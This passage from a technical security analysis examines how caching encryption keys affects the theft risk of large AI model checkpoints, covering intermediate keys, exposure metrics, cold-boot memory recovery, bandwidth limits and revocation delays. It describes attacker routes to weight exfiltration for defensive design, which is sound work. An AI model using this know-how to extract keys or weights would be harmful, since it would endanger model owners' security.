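| Keystore | The keys that wrap the data keys | Tens of thousands |
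| Root Keystore | The key that wraps Keystore's keys | Hundreds |
| Distributor | The key that wraps Root Keystore's keys | Hundreds |
| Physical safes | A backup of the distributor's key | A few |

Keystore, a fast internal key service, handled about 10 million requests per second. Storage systems split data into chunks of up to several gigabytes, each with its own data key, which Keystore unwraps.

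Most Google Cloud storage systems add their own wrapping keys between Keystore's keys and the data keys, so they can unwrap data keys locally instead of calling Keystore for every chunk. Google Cloud says this keeps latency low but publishes no figures for how many Keystore calls it avoids.

The upper layers make it possible to run Keystore on ordinary production machines. Keystore's servers keep their keys in memory, so they don't need the layer above them for each request. Root Keystore can therefore be much smaller, and it runs only on dedicated machines. The distributor runs on those machines too and keeps its key only in memory. A new distributor instance gets the key from one that is already running. At fixed intervals, each instance also compares its keys with those of a randomly chosen peer, so the system has no central server that could fail. The copies in the safes are for when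 every instance in a region goes down at once.

When a checkpoint has only Google's default encryption, the customer's host receives plaintext from the storage system and makes no Cloud KMS requests, so Cloud KMS quotas don't limit how fast a cluster can load it. But the customer gives up control, because Google assigns the wrapping keys in Keystore to services instead of customers, and one key typically protects data from many customers. A customer who wants a separate root key has to use Cloud KMS.

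### Double wrapping in Parquet

Apache Parquet is a file format for large tables. Model checkpoints rarely use it, but clusters that analyze Parquet files have the same problem on a smaller scale, because many workers open many files that each contain several data keys. In Parquet's single wrapping, the root key wraps every data key directly. In double wrapping, the writing program generates a random intermediate key, has the KMS wrap it once, and uses it to wrap the data keys locally. A reading program has the KMS unwrap the intermediate key, then unwraps the data keys itself.

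The intermediate key stays in the memory of the program that uses it, according to Apache Arrow's *Parquet Modular Encryption (Columnar Encryption)*. Blue, Gershinsky and colleagues made double wrapping the default in *PARQUET-1854* and set the cache lifetime to 10 minutes. Their data keys and intermediate keys are both 128 bits long by default, half the length AWS uses.

*Protecting Sensitive Tabular Data in Hybrid Clouds* (2023) measured what double wrapping saves. The test ran a query over synthetic medical records on a three-machine cluster in a public cloud. To represent keys kept on a customer's own premises, the researchers placed the KMS at a remote location, and each call took about 470 milliseconds. The query took, in seconds:

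| Patients | Plaintext | Single wrapping | Double wrapping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 33 | 45 | 34 |
| 20,000 | 34 | 48 | 36 |
| 40,000 | 37 | 51 | 40 |
| 60,000 | 41 | 52 | 43 |

Single wrapping added 11 to 14 seconds regardless of the amount of data, as expected if that time was spent waiting for keys. Double wrapping added 1 to 3 seconds. The query used 15 root keys, so even fetching every intermediate key one after another would have taken about 7 seconds.

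When the KMS was close to the cluster, both kinds of wrapping took the same time, at most a second longer than plaintext. An intermediate key may therefore save little time for a checkpoint whose keys are in the same cloud region, as long as the cluster stays under its quota. The largest data set in the test was 341 MB, which was too small to show any effect of throttling.

Parquet's double wrapping saves fewer requests when many processes write the files. Apache Arrow's source code shows that each writing process generates its own intermediate key. If 16 processes wrote the example checkpoint and every host read every file, the cluster would make 32,000 requests. If 1,000 processes wrote one file each, the checkpoint would have 1,000 intermediate keys and double wrapping would save nothing. AWS's keyring avoids this because all writers can use the same branch key from the table.

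Gershinsky's *Two-tier encryption key management* proposes a remedy for Spark, which distributes analysis over many machines. Spark's driver, the process that coordinates the workers, would generate one intermediate key and send it to all of them. The driver would also handle the KMS requests when the workers later read encrypted files. A coordinator like this could reduce the example cluster's KMS requests to one, but every worker would still receive the key.

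### What one cached key can open

The four systems put the cached wrapping key in different places, which determines who could misuse it:

| System | Where the cached wrapping key sits | What the loading host receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWS hierarchical keyring | The host's memory | Branch key and data keys |
| Parquet double wrapping | The memory of each reading or writing process | Intermediate key and data keys |
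| S3 Bucket Keys | S3 | Plaintext files |
| Google's default encryption | Keystore and the storage systems | Plaintext files |

Anyone who has an intermediate key can unwrap every data key beneath it without calling the KMS. When each file is read once per copy, a host normally obtains data keys only for its own 62 or 63 files, a sixteenth of the checkpoint. If one intermediate key covers the whole checkpoint, that host can unwrap all 1,000 data keys, so an attacker may need to break into only one host to get the whole model.

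The attacker would also need the encrypted files and their wrapped keys, which are in storage. A loading host usually has permission to read the entire checkpoint there. An operator could restrict each host to its own files, but then only the storage service's permissions would protect the other fifteen sixteenths of the checkpoint from that host.

If one intermediate key covers a whole training run, it opens every checkpoint the writers have already encrypted with it and every one they save until they switch to a new key version. At one save every 33 minutes, the key opens about 43 more checkpoints, or 35 TB, each day.

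A host with the intermediate key can encrypt as well as decrypt, because the key is symmetric. An intruder on that host therefore no longer needs permission to wrap keys at the KMS to prepare a false checkpoint. With a branch key in memory, the intruder can pick a salt, derive a valid wrapping key and wrap their own data key. If the intruder can also write to storage, other hosts will load the substituted weights without an error. Signing the files with a key that readers don't have would prevent this.

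A host that reads through S3 or Google's storage systems never receives a wrapping key, so an intruder there has to request each file from the storage service. The risk moves to the service, where one bucket-level key may open many checkpoints in that bucket.

Another option is to keep the intermediate key on the host but outside the loading program. Kubernetes tried using a separate process to unwrap keys for the server, but rejected the design because the local calls were too slow. They averaged 30 milliseconds in its tests, although more than half finished within 6.4 milliseconds. A checkpoint loader makes far fewer calls, so a host that opens 62 or 63 files would wait about two seconds in total at that average, and could overlap most of the wait with the transfer. The separate process would protect the key from a flaw in the loading program, but not from an intruder who controls the whole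 host.

### Dividing a checkpoint among several intermediate keys

An operator can limit the reach of each key by using more of them. The number of requests is then

requests = readers × distinct intermediate keys per reader

If each checkpoint has its own key instead of sharing one key per run, a stolen key opens only one checkpoint. Loading a checkpoint still takes 2,000 requests across the cluster because each host still needs one key. Each save, however, also requires a new branch key, which takes two KMS calls and adds an entry to the table. AWS's *Implementing least privileged permissions* recommends that only administrators create branch keys, so a coordinating machine with that permission should create them, not the training hosts.

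Per-run keys would save requests only if the hosts kept them in memory between restarts. The hosts could then open the new checkpoint without a KMS call, which a data-key cache doesn't allow. But at Meta's interruption rate, the example cluster restarts 4.6 times a day, and fetching a new key each time takes only 9,200 requests a day. Avoiding so few requests is hardly worthwhile, and holding a key for the five hours between restarts would give someone much longer to steal it. A key per checkpoint seems better for nearly any training job.

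Dividing a single checkpoint among several keys has a less uniform effect. Suppose that each key covers a consecutive block of files, and that the 16 hosts of a copy also read consecutive blocks:

| Intermediate keys | Files under each | Requests, each file read once per copy | Share of the checkpoint one host can open | Requests, every host reads every file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 100% | 2,000 |
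| 16 | 62 or 63 | 2,000 | 6.25% | 32,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 14,000 | 7% | 200,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 125,000 | 6.25% | 2,000,000 |

Sixteen keys are ideal if the blocks match the way the hosts divide the files. Each host then needs one key, the total stays at 2,000, and no host can open more than its own share. Using 100 keys requires seven times as many requests and lets each host open slightly more files, because the blocks of 10 files no longer line up with the hosts' shares.

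Dividing the checkpoint among several wrapping keys is pointless when every host reads every file, because each host fetches all the keys and can still open everything, and the cluster makes more requests. The same happens with 16 keys if the hosts take files in rotation, or if a later job divides the checkpoint among hosts differently. Whoever writes the checkpoint has to know the loading layout in advance, which is realistic for a training job that restarts with the same configuration but less so for a released model.

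The access policy also has to enforce the division, because otherwise a host that needs only the key for block 3 could request the other 15 from the KMS. When AWS wraps a branch key, it includes the key's identifier in the encryption context, and AWS's *Encryption context* says that access policies can use that context as a condition. An administrator could therefore create 16 roles, one for each position in a model copy, and allow each role to unwrap only its own branch key. The 125 hosts in the same position would share a role. When a machine fails, its replacement has to receive the role for that position. A host that changes position should lose its old role and clear the old key from memory.

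## Which hosts hold usable keys, and what caching adds

A host can open an encrypted file by asking the KMS to unwrap the file's data key, which requires permission, or by using a copy of the key already in its memory, which doesn't. A key's authorized set is the hosts whose credentials currently let them have the KMS unwrap it. Its usable-key set is the hosts that hold it in plaintext at a given moment.

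*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists control over who can decrypt the weights among the advantages of a KMS. Decryption requires authorization under the KMS's access policy, whereas without a KMS anybody "knowing the key" can decrypt the weights. Caching partly removes this advantage, because a host with a cached key can decrypt regardless of the policy.

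In the example cluster, all 2,000 hosts may belong to the authorized set for file 17's key all day. If each copy of the model reads each file once, only 125 hosts enter the usable-key set for that key, and without a cache they leave it after a few seconds. An administrator controls the authorized set by editing a policy, but the usable-key set depends on what the software on each host does with its memory, which the KMS does not record.

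An attacker may also add themselves to the authorized set. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the model owner's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in S3, and edits the key's policy to allow themselves to decrypt. This attack doesn't involve any loading host, so caching doesn't affect it.

### Measuring exposure

How much a design exposes depends on how many hosts hold usable keys, how many files those keys open, and how long the hosts keep them. Multiplying the three gives a rough measure:

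exposure = hosts × files each host can open × time

The unit is the file-hour, meaning that one host can open one file for one hour. The measure assumes every host is equally easy to break into, which is crude but good enough for comparing designs on a single cluster.

Suppose each copy reads each file once, the load takes 3 minutes 13 seconds, and cached keys have a maximum age of five minutes. Without a cache, a host reading its 62 or 63 files holds one key in memory at a time, each for about three seconds.

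| Design | KMS requests | Files one host can open at once | Exposure per load |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cache | 125,000 | 1 | 107 file-hours |
| File keys, cached for 5 minutes | 125,000 | Up to 63 | 10,400 file-hours |
| One intermediate key, cached for 5 minutes | 2,000 | 1,000 | 167,000 file-hours |
| One intermediate key, kept for 5 hours until the next restart | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10 million file-hours |

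Caching the file keys is not worthwhile here, because it multiplies the exposure by almost 100 and saves no requests. The intermediate key increases exposure by another factor of 16 but removes nearly all the requests.

The operator can reduce exposure without adding requests. If each host erases the intermediate key as soon as the load ends, exposure falls from 167,000 file-hours to 107,000. With 16 intermediate keys that match the hosts' shares of the checkpoint, it falls further to 6,700, which is less than with cached file keys.

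### Sixteen hosts or one

With file keys, an attacker who breaks into one host gets the keys to a sixteenth of the checkpoint. To open all of it, the attacker needs one host from each of the 16 positions in a model copy. The hosts can belong to different copies, because 125 hosts share each position. An attacker who broke into hosts at random would need about 54 of them on average to cover every position. If the hosts cache one intermediate key for the whole checkpoint, an attacker can open all of it from any one host.

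This comparison assumes an access policy that limits each position to its own files. If the KMS instead lets every host unwrap every data key, an intruder on one host can request the 900 or so keys that the host never needed, whether or not it has a cache, and so doesn't need access to sixteen hosts.

The file layout also affects how many hosts an attacker needs. When 16 hosts share a copy of a release like DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, each may have to open all 58 files. Each host then keeps a sixteenth of the weights but receives the keys to the whole checkpoint, so an attacker needs only one host, even with file keys. In the cluster's changed layout, where each host opens four times as many files as usual, a host gets the keys to 250 files and an attacker needs at least four hosts.

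### The odds across 2,000 hosts

Suppose an attacker has a chance p of compromising any given host during some period, and that the hosts fall independently of one another. The chance that the attacker gets at least one of n hosts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.1%, a value chosen only for illustration, this is about 1.6% for 16 hosts and 86% for 2,000. The 86% figure applies when every host in the cluster fetches the intermediate key. The 1.6% figure applies when one copy of the model reads the checkpoint from storage and passes the weights to the other 124 copies, as in the faster Orbax test, because only the 16 hosts running that copy ever hold the key.

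For file keys with a strict policy, the same reasoning gives an attacker an 11.8% chance of compromising at least one of the 125 hosts in a given position, and about a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of doing so in all 16 positions. That second figure is unreliable because the hosts run the same operating system, drivers and loading program, usually installed from one software image, so a flaw that lets an attacker into one host probably lets them into all of them.

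In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how to protect models from theft, the US research organization RAND notes that flaws in widely used software are hard to find, but once an attacker has one, each further use may take few additional resources. RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws in nine years in OpenSSL, a library that many servers use for encrypted connections. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a more direct route, in which the attacker compromises the system that builds the software and adds malicious code to the program that decrypts the weights. Every host that installs the new version then runs the attacker's code.

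A small change to the formula allows for shared flaws. Let q be the chance that the attacker finds a way into every host at once:

P(at least one host) = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ
P(all 16 positions) ≈ q

The second line is approximate because it omits the chance of covering all 16 positions through separate break-ins, which is only 10⁻¹⁵. If q is also 0.1%, the chance of compromising at least one of 2,000 hosts stays at about 86%, but the chance of covering all 16 positions rises from 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.1%. Dividing the keys among hosts therefore protects well against isolated failures, such as a stolen password for one machine, but hardly at all against a flaw in the shared image.

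Correlation also makes the 86% figure too high for some clusters. If every compromise came from a shared flaw, an attacker would get either all the hosts or none, and a cluster of 2,000 would be no easier to break into than a single machine. Real clusters fall between fully independent and fully correlated compromises, so the formula is better for comparing designs than for estimating the risk of theft.

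### The objection that the host already has the weights

Caching a data key on a training host arguably gives an intruder there nothing new. The host holds decrypted weights for as long as the job runs, and its credentials let it request keys from the KMS, so the intruder can copy the weights or request the keys without using the cache.

The claim about the weights is true only for the part of the model that the host loaded. If a complete model fits on one host, the intruder can copy all 800 GB from memory, and no key could reveal more of that checkpoint. If 16 hosts share a copy, each holds about 50 GB.

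The intruder can also call the KMS, as long as the host has permission and the service is reachable. Request quotas would hardly slow them down. Even a CloudHSM key store, which is limited to 1,800 requests per second, could unwrap the checkpoint's 1,000 keys in under a second.

But even with these two facts, the cache is harmless only if the cached key decrypts nothing more than the intruder could already get, lasts no longer than the intruder's existing access, leaves the same traces, and is no easier to copy off the host.

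An ordinary file key usually meets the first of these conditions, because it opens a file whose contents are already in the host's memory. An intermediate key doesn't, because it also opens the rest of the checkpoint and sometimes other checkpoints from the same run. A strict KMS policy wouldn't help, since a host that holds the intermediate key no longer needs to call the KMS.

The key can also remain on the host after the weights are gone. When a job ends, its memory is freed, but a separate caching program may keep running. An operator who sets a maximum age of 24 hours to reduce requests during debugging could leave keys on machines that have since moved to another team's job. AWS recommends a short maximum age partly because a key's access policy may change while the key is in the cache. A thief who copies the key can use it long after it leaves the cache because, as *Akeso* (Gloudemans,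 Niroula and colleagues, 2025) points out, current methods of key rotation do not re-encrypt existing files.

A short lifetime for cached keys does little against an intruder who stays on the host. The example cluster restarts about every five hours, so the intruder can wait for the next load and take the keys as they arrive. Erasing keys early helps more against someone who has access only briefly or obtains a single copy of the host's memory.

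The KMS log is another reason to make hosts call the service to unwrap data keys. If a host normally makes 62 or 63 requests per load, 900 more are easy to notice. With a cached intermediate key, the same host can unwrap all 1,000 data keys without adding an entry to that log. The storage service may still record the downloads if the operator has turned on logging there and the attacker doesn't already have the files.

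For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline by default and connecting it only when a host needs to decrypt weights. The example cluster spends about 15 minutes a day loading checkpoints, so its KMS could stay offline 99% of the time. If the hosts kept an intermediate key between loads, an intruder could decrypt the checkpoint even while the KMS was offline.

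### Small keys and bandwidth limits

Some defenses rely on model weights being large and therefore slow to move. In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its model weights. The company expected to make the limits low enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would struggle to remove the weights before being noticed.

The effect of such a limit on the example checkpoint is easy to calculate:

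| Outgoing rate | One host's 50 GB of weights | The 800 GB checkpoint | All 1,000 file keys (32 KB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 6.7 min | 1.8 h | 0.3 ms |
| 10 MB per second | 83 min | 22 h | 3 ms |
| 1 MB per second | 14 h | 9.3 days | 32 ms |
| 10 KB per second | 58 days | 2.5 years | 3.2 s |

A data-transfer limit that would delay copying the checkpoint by years would delay copying its keys by only seconds, because an intermediate key is 32 bytes. A person could write one on paper as 64 hexadecimal characters. RAND similarly considers a model's architecture harder to protect than its weights, because the architecture is small enough to send over a network or for an engineer to remember.

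The key is useful to the thief only if they can get the ciphertext by another route. That is plausible, because encryption is meant to let the owner store files in less protected places. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that encrypted weights can be stored at a lower security level than the environment that decrypts them, for example in ordinary cloud storage. This is sound as long as the key doesn't escape. An operator who relies on limiting bandwidth should therefore also limit it for the storage service and its backups, or avoid giving hosts keys at all.

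Under client-side encryption, even a host without a cache receives 62 or 63 keys during a load, and an intruder present at the time can send them out. Under a strict policy, an attacker needs 16 hosts to collect the keys for the whole checkpoint this way, whereas with a cached intermediate key, one short message from one host is enough. Under server-side encryption, the host never receives a key, so a thief there has to move the weights, and the bandwidth limit works as intended.

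The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about limiting output rates. Some considered it an extremely useful defense that barely affects legitimate work, while others thought it was ineffective and harmful to normal use. Caching keys on hosts strengthens the case against relying on output rate limits.

The skeptic's objection therefore holds in a fairly narrow case. If each file has its own key, the host loads whole files and could request the same keys from the KMS anyway, and no bandwidth limit slows the copying of the weights, then caching a key for a few minutes gives an attacker very little extra. The objection fails when many hosts cache one intermediate key and each holds only part of the model. It also fails when the owner relies on the size of the weights to slow a thief down, because keys are small and can be copied quickly.

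### Recovering keys from memory

An intruder with administrator rights on a running host can normally read any program's memory, so they can take a cached key remotely without any special technique. Researchers have also recovered keys from machines they could physically reach but not log into.

Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008) showed in *Lest We Remember* that ordinary memory chips keep their contents briefly after losing power. They tested six computers made between 1999 and 2007. At normal temperatures, the fastest-fading memory lost everything in about 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took an average of 35 seconds. When they cooled the chips to about −50°C with an upturned can of compressed-air duster, fewer than 1% of the bits typically changed in ten minutes without power. That gives an attacker time to move the chips to another machine and read them.

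The attack works even if some bits have changed, because programs usually expand an AES key into a longer set of values, the key schedule, and keep it in memory to save time. The schedule for a 256-bit key takes up 240 bytes. All of these values are derived from the original key, so they work like an error-correcting code. Halderman and colleagues could rebuild nearly any 128-bit AES key in a few seconds when 10% of the bits had changed. They also wrote programs that find keys automatically in a copy of the memory, so a thief doesn't have to know where the cache was. A loader that erases a data key should therefore also erase its key schedule.

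Many servers use error-correcting memory and clear it at startup, which blocks the simplest version of the attack, but an attacker can move the chips to a machine that doesn't clear them. Halderman and colleagues found that newer, denser memory tended to lose its contents faster, so their timings are a poor guide to how long current servers' memory keeps its contents. The attack also requires someone to open the machine, which is much harder in a guarded data center than with a stolen laptop.

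Keys can also end up on disk. The operating system may save a copy of a program's memory when it crashes, called a crash dump, and may move some memory contents to disk when memory runs short, called swapping. A snapshot of a virtual machine may include all of its memory. A cache's maximum age has no effect on these copies, so a key that should last five minutes can survive for months in a folder of old crash reports. On Linux, a caching program can request that certain memory stay out of crash dumps and swap, and an operator can disable both on hosts that handle keys.

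Erasing a key from memory can be difficult too. Python usually stores binary data as `bytes`, which can't be modified, so a loader written purely in Python can discard a key but can't reliably overwrite it. The old copy stays in memory until something else reuses the space.

Dunn, Lee and colleagues (2012) found in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Machine* that sensitive data can outlast the program that used it. On a Linux system, they recovered the contents of windows, audio buffers and device drivers long after the programs had ended, even when the system wiped memory as programs released it. According to a USENIX conference report, in one test they sent random markers through the machine's input and output channels and then searched its memory. They nearly always found the markers, but never when they ran the programs in Lacuna, their system for private sessions.

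Those tests didn't cover keys from a KMS, which probably leave fewer traces of this kind. The KMS's reply reaches the host over an encrypted connection, and the loading program normally decrypts it, so the operating system's network buffers should contain only ciphertext.

### Measured exposure in Keypad and CleanOS

Researchers have measured how much a key cache exposes in two systems for mobile devices. *Keypad* (Geambasu, John and colleagues, 2011) describes an encrypted file system for laptops that is close to the client-side design for checkpoints. Each file has its own data key, and a remote server holds the key that wraps it. The laptop has to contact the server to open a file, and the server logs the request. If someone steals the laptop, the owner can see which files the thief opened and block access to the rest.

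A cache weakens this, because the thief can use any key still in memory without contacting the server. Geambasu and colleagues therefore adopt a cautious rule. If keys expire after a time T_exp, the owner must treat as exposed every file whose key the laptop fetched after

T_loss − T_exp

where T_loss is the last time the owner knew where the laptop was. The same rule works for a host in a cluster. If keys expire after five minutes and an attacker breaks in ten minutes after a load, the load's keys should be gone, provided that the host really erased them and left no copies on disk. If the attacker breaks in during the load, the owner must count every key that the host had fetched by then, and a single intermediate key counts as all 1,000 files.

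Keypad's tests suggest that short caching times are enough. In one test, a laptop compiled the Apache web server, which took 75,744 reads and writes. When keys expired after 100 seconds, only 486 of these needed the key server, a cache hit rate of 99.4%. The best expiration time depended on the network. On a fast local network, about 10 seconds gave nearly all the benefit. On a simulated 3G connection, extending the expiration time from 1 second to 100 cut the compilation from 79 minutes to 9.

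Geambasu and colleagues measured exposure using a record of one author's work over 12 days. With a 100-second expiration time, the laptop had an average of 38 keys in memory, most of them because Keypad prefetched the keys for a whole directory after three cache misses in it. The same choice applies to checkpoint loaders on a smaller scale. Requesting one key ahead hides the latency and leaves two keys in memory, while requesting them all at the start leaves 62 or 63.

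Keypad can also use a paired phone as something like an intermediate cache, which stores keys for whole directories and supplies them to the laptop over Bluetooth. If a thief takes only the laptop, the phone's records still show which files the thief opened. If the thief takes both, the owner knows only which directories were at risk.

These figures come from one person's office work. Geambasu and colleagues considered the threat of a stolen device and explicitly excluded malware on a machine still in use, which is the more likely threat to a cluster. They measured how many keys a cache accumulates but not how often attackers take them.

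*CleanOS* (Tang, Ames and colleagues, 2012) removes keys according to use instead of age. This modified version of Android encrypts sensitive data and moves the key to a cloud service when an app hasn't used the data for a while, a process called idle eviction. According to USENIX, it reduced the exposure of sensitive data in an email app by roughly 90% without changes to the app. When the researchers adapted the app to mark its own sensitive data, the exposure of message content fell to 0.3% of the unmodified app's level. They had also found that 13 of 14 ordinary Android apps kept sensitive data unencrypted in memory or storage.

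Idle eviction would suit a training cluster well, because the hosts use their keys for about three minutes and then leave them idle for five hours. Erasing the keys when the load finishes would cut the time hosts hold them by 99%. This would require no extra requests if each checkpoint has its own intermediate key, since the next restart normally needs a new key anyway.

*TinMan* (2015), which describes a later system for phones, criticizes CleanOS because an app still has to decrypt data in memory to use it, and malware or a physical attack may reach it there. An email password is idle most of the time, so its exposure is small. Model weights are in constant use while a job runs, so idle eviction does not protect them on the hosts, though it can protect the checkpoint's keys.

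### Reducing the machines with access

Security recommendations for AI developers mostly aim to limit the number of places where the weights exist. RAND defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. At SL2, a developer stores the weights only on servers, secures all encryption keys in a key management system, and confines copies of the weights to a limited number of monitored systems. SL3 adds dedicated machines for the weights and the data that secures them, and requires staff to access the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware-enforced limits on output rate and hosts whose hardware isolates the weights during use.

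RAND warns that strong protection elsewhere doesn't help if a less secure copy of the weights exists. A cached intermediate key can amount to such a copy when the attacker can also reach the ciphertext. An inventory that lists only decrypted weights would show each host in the example cluster as holding 50 GB, although each could decrypt 800 GB.

RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some argued that security is impossible unless the number falls to the low tens, and others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Caching can make a count based on the KMS policy too low, because anyone with administrator rights on a host that holds the intermediate key can decrypt the whole checkpoint, even if the policy gives them no permissions.

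Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, activated in May 2025, includes requirements that two people authorize access to model weights and that staff computers run only approved programs. Anthropic designed these measures to protect the weights against non-state attackers. Two-party authorization offers little protection against an intruder on a loading host if it applies only to requests from people, because the host fetches its keys automatically. Approved-program lists would help more if the operator also applied them to the cluster, because an intruder would find it harder to run a tool that searches memory for keys.

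A large cluster can't follow RAND's advice literally, because 2,000 hosts that run a model must all have weights in memory. But the operator can give keys to far fewer hosts. If one copy of the model reads the checkpoint and sends the weights to the other copies, only the 16 hosts running that copy need keys. If the storage service decrypts the files, none of the 2,000 hosts need keys.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* goes much further and proposes purpose-built facilities for running models at SL5. They would use strict partitions and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. A link that blocks all outgoing data would stop a 32-byte key as well as 800 GB of weights, whereas a bandwidth limit can't stop the key. RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would make these facilities unsuitable for most uses, and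 recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

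## Revocation, rotation and audit while keys are cached

When a host asks the KMS to unwrap a data key, the KMS also checks that the host still has permission and writes a log entry. A host that uses a cached key skips both steps. The host may therefore keep decrypting files for a time after an administrator withdraws its permission, and an investigator may be unable to tell which files it opened.

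### What the KMS checks and records

The permission check can cover more than the caller's identity. Trail of Bits describes AWS key policies that accept requests only from a particular private network or only with a particular encryption context. A cached key works even if these conditions are not met.

According to AWS's *Decrypt*, each log entry contains the caller's identity and network address, the time, the root key and the encryption context. It omits the wrapped and plaintext keys, so an investigator can tell which file a host asked to open only if the encryption context identifies the file. Failed requests also produce log entries.

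Google Cloud may keep no such record even without a cache. Its *Cloud Key Management Service audit logging* puts `Decrypt` in the Data Access category, and the security company Tenable notes in *Ensure That Cloud Audit Logging Is Configured Properly* that these logs are off by default. Operators can also exempt chosen accounts from them, and a loading cluster's account is tempting to exempt because it produces so many entries.

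S3's bucket-level keys remove most of the audit record on AWS. AWS states that requests that reuse such a key don't call the KMS or check the key policy, and that the remaining log entries name the bucket instead of the file. Since 2,000 hosts with the same role and restrictions count as one requester, a single entry could cover all of them.

For the example cluster, one load leaves these entries in the KMS log:

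| How the cluster reads the checkpoint | Entries per load | What an entry can identify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A key per file, no cache, each file read once per copy | 125,000 | Host and file |
| One intermediate key, cached on each host | 2,000 | Host and intermediate key |
| S3 decrypts 8 MB ranges without a bucket-level key | 12.5 million | Caller and file |
| S3 decrypts with a bucket-level key | Possibly only a few | The caller that triggered the fetch, and the bucket |

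Losing the policy check matters less in the last case because S3 still checks its own permissions on every download, so an administrator can block a host there. But a host with a cached key and a local copy of the ciphertext can decrypt it without contacting any service.

### How long a host can keep decrypting

If a cache has a maximum age A, and an entry has age u when the KMS starts refusing the host's requests, the host can keep using that entry for another A − u. This delay is longest, at A, when the host fetched the key just before the refusals began. If hosts filled their caches at evenly spread times, the delay averages A/2.

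The KMS also needs time to apply the administrator's change. If this takes D, a host can still fetch a fresh key until the end of D:

worst delay = D + A
average delay = D + A/2

With a five-minute cache, the average is therefore two and a half minutes plus D. The providers give quite different values for D:

| Change | Delay at the key service | Worst delay with a 5-minute cache |
| --- | --- | --- |
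| AWS, most changes | Usually under a few seconds, sometimes several minutes | Usually about 5 min |
| AWS, permission that depends on a key's tags or aliases | Up to 5 min | 10 min |
| Google, removing a caller's permission | Seconds | About 5 min |
| Google, disabling a key version | Typically up to 1 min, exceptionally several hours | Typically 6 min |
| Yandex Cloud, deactivating a key | Up to 3 h | 3 h 5 min |

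These figures come from AWS's *Amazon KMS eventual consistency*, an AWS troubleshooting page, Google Cloud's *Cloud KMS resource consistency* and the documentation of Yandex Cloud, a Russian provider. On Google and Yandex, enabling a key takes effect immediately, but disabling one takes longer. Both advise administrators who need to cut off access quickly to remove the caller's permission instead. This is also less disruptive, because disabling the root key would stop all 2,000 hosts from reloading the checkpoint.

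The average of A/2 is misleading for a synchronous cluster, where every host fetches its keys at about the same time. At 4.6 restarts a day, a five-minute cache contains keys for 23 minutes a day. The cache adds no delay if the administrator revokes access outside those minutes, but during a load nearly every host has a freshly cached key.

Alerts are especially likely during a load, because that is when hosts make their requests. Suppose an administrator withdraws one host's permission a minute into a load of 3 minutes 13 seconds. Without a cache, the host has opened about 20 of its 62 or 63 files and can open few more. With an intermediate key cached for five minutes, it can finish the load more than a minute and a half before the key expires.

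An administrator can shorten the delay by restarting the loading program, which empties its cache. The Java and Python versions of the AWS Encryption SDK also have a null cache, which AWS describes as a way to disable caching temporarily. Every lookup in it misses, so the KMS checks permission each time. If a cache refreshes keys in the background and keeps the old key when a refresh fails, it also needs a fixed expiry time. Otherwise, a host could keep using the key indefinitely after losing permission.

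Some caches have no maximum age. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted EBS volume, a network disk attached to a virtual machine. The data key stays in the host's dedicated hardware for as long as the disk is attached, so disabling the root key has no effect until someone detaches the disk and tries to attach it again. A host that saved a downloaded checkpoint to such a disk could read it for months after the owner disabled the disk's root key.

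The delay is hard to calculate for services that cache keys on the customer's behalf. AWS doesn't say how long S3 keeps a bucket-level key. A question on AWS's user forum, *Caching for deleted keys*, gives a range of 5 minutes to 24 hours depending on the service, and the only answer repeats that range without citing documentation. An operator who needs a firm number would have to disable a test key and measure how long downloads continue.

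### When someone has copied the key

The formulas apply only to software that obeys the maximum age. An intruder who has copied a key from a host's memory can use it for as long as files encrypted under it exist. A short maximum age still limits how long an honest host keeps access it should have lost, such as when the machine moves to another team, and it leaves fewer cached keys for a later intruder to find. Once a key has leaked, the owner has to change something about the stored checkpoint.

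There are three common responses, which people often confuse because all of them go by the name "key rotation". Rotating the root key gives the KMS new key material for future wrapping. Rewrapping decrypts each data key and encrypts it again under a different root key. Re-encryption decrypts the files themselves and encrypts them under new data keys. For the example checkpoint:

| Response | KMS calls | Data moved | Encryption work on one processor core | Effect on someone who has the old data keys |
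| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rotate the root key | 1 | None | None | None |
| Rewrap the data keys | About 1,000 | Under 1 MB | Negligible | None |
| Re-encrypt the files | 2,000 | 800 GB read, 800 GB written | 6 min | Shuts them out, unless they have copied the old ciphertext |

### Rotating the root key

Rotation takes almost no work but gives the least protection. AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* states that rotation does not change existing data keys or re-encrypt any data, and that it won't help with a compromised data key. AWS KMS keeps the old key material and automatically uses it to unwrap old data keys, so the loading software needs no changes. An attacker who still has permission to call `Decrypt` can therefore unwrap them too. Trail of Bits warns that rotating a compromised root key leaves the data keys under it decryptable.

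In separate guidance, AWS advises against rotation unless a regulation or contract requires it, because keeping the old key material means rotation adds no security. This slightly overstates the case, since rotation would prevent someone who obtained one version of a root key from unwrapping the keys of later checkpoints. But AWS designed its HSMs so that root keys never leave them in usable form, and caching exposes data keys and intermediate keys, which rotation doesn't change.

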